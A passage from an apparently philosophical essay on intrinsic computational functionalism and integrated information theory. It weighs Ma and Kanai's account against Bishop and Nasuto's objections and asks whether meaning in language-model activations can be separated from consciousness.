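The broader position is called intrinsic computational functionalism. It holds that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it must depend on organization that the system has regardless of how anyone interprets it. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate three choices that researchers make when they describe a system:

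- **Label:** what to call a state, such as "1" or "cat". A different name changes no prediction about what the system will do.
- **Partition:** where the system ends, which variables describe its states, and which interventions to consider. These choices can be wrong, because the interventions may not have the predicted effects.
- **Grain:** how much detail to include. Once researchers have chosen a partition and a criterion, the system's own transitions determine the answer.

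Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on the observer but deny that the system's organization does too. For a noun probe, the word "noun" would be a label, while the division of activations along the probe's direction would be part of a partition, which researchers can test by intervening. This fits causal testing well. But "noun", unlike the "1" that an engineer assigns to a voltage, predicts which side of the division new words will fall on, including "poor" in "the poor", and the prediction can fail. The question about probed labels therefore falls somewhere between the first two choices.

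Ma and Kanai also require that the variables of a potentially conscious system constrain one another. A bimetallic strip that bends with temperature fails because, in a simple description, it has only one variable. A single pass through a transformer would also seem to fail, because influence runs in only one direction. Ma and Kanai make only the narrower claim that a chatbot's activations don't persist from one session to the next. Their full account of consciousness therefore requires something like the loops that IIT requires, although merging states by their possible futures does not.

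Bishop and Nasuto (2026) replied to a draft and a social media post by Kanai in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They accept that voltages affect other voltages whether or not anyone is watching. But they argue that "the right causal organization" describes a class of possible systems, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. They conclude that Kanai has only moved the abstraction from labels to causal structure.

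The general problem appears in a logic gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts means "true".

The gate shows that labels depend on an observer, which Ma and Kanai already grant. Both descriptions of the gate predict the same voltages. The argument about classes seems too strong to me, because it applies to every scientific category. Somebody also has to decide which systems count as self-maintaining and metabolically organized, the class to which Bishop and Nasuto attribute consciousness.

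The objection is stronger against the choice of boundary and interface. Ma and Kanai answer that a bad choice will make predictions fail, but two different choices can both predict correctly. In the four-state machine, an engineer who records only the even-or-odd output and one who also monitors the number of 0s could both describe the machine without error. They would disagree about whether "even number of 0s" belongs to its functional structure, and no experiment on the machine would show who was right.

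Bishop and Nasuto also argue that two systems could share a causal organization although only one of them is alive. A living body has a stake in its own survival, so hunger matters to it in a way that no state of a computer matters to the computer. Their argument is about consciousness, but if content also required such a stake, the noun probe and the letter-"e" probe would both fail on every language model, as they do under IIT.

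### Meaning without feeling

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi would refuse to separate IIT's account of meaning from its account of consciousness, since they hold that the feeling is the meaning. But much of the mathematics can be separated from the account of consciousness. The detectors of B1 and B2 differed even in the simplified calculation, which ignored their loops, so feed-forward versions of the two networks would differ in the same way.

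IIT requires integration because one of its axioms is that every experience is a unified whole. Someone who wants to explain only what a network represents doesn't need that axiom and has no obvious reason to require a φ_s above zero.

Without this requirement, though, the theory doesn't determine which units belong to the system. Take the chain in which B copies A and C copies B, with all three units on. If the system consists of all three, B's state has a cause (A was on) and an effect (C will be on), each with 1 ibit, so B would count as a distinction. If the system consists of only B and C, B's cause lies outside it and no distinctions remain. The choice doesn't arise in IIT because neither set is a complex, but a version without complexes would leave it to the researcher. For a transformer, the researcher could reasonably include everything from the input tokens to the next-token probabilities,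 which would give the activations at layer 30 both causes and effects within the system.

The separated version would also lose IIT's reason for calling the structure a meaning. According to IIT, the structure of a grid means extended space because having that structure is the same thing as experiencing space. Without that identity, a Φ-structure describes in detail how units affect one another, and something else has to connect it with space or nouns. The connection could come from what usually causes a state in the network's environment, or from how the network uses the state to produce its output, but IIT excludes both from meaning. A version of the theory without consciousness could still show that the detectors of B1 and B2 have different causal roles, but it would need one of these additions to explain why B1's detector means "segment".
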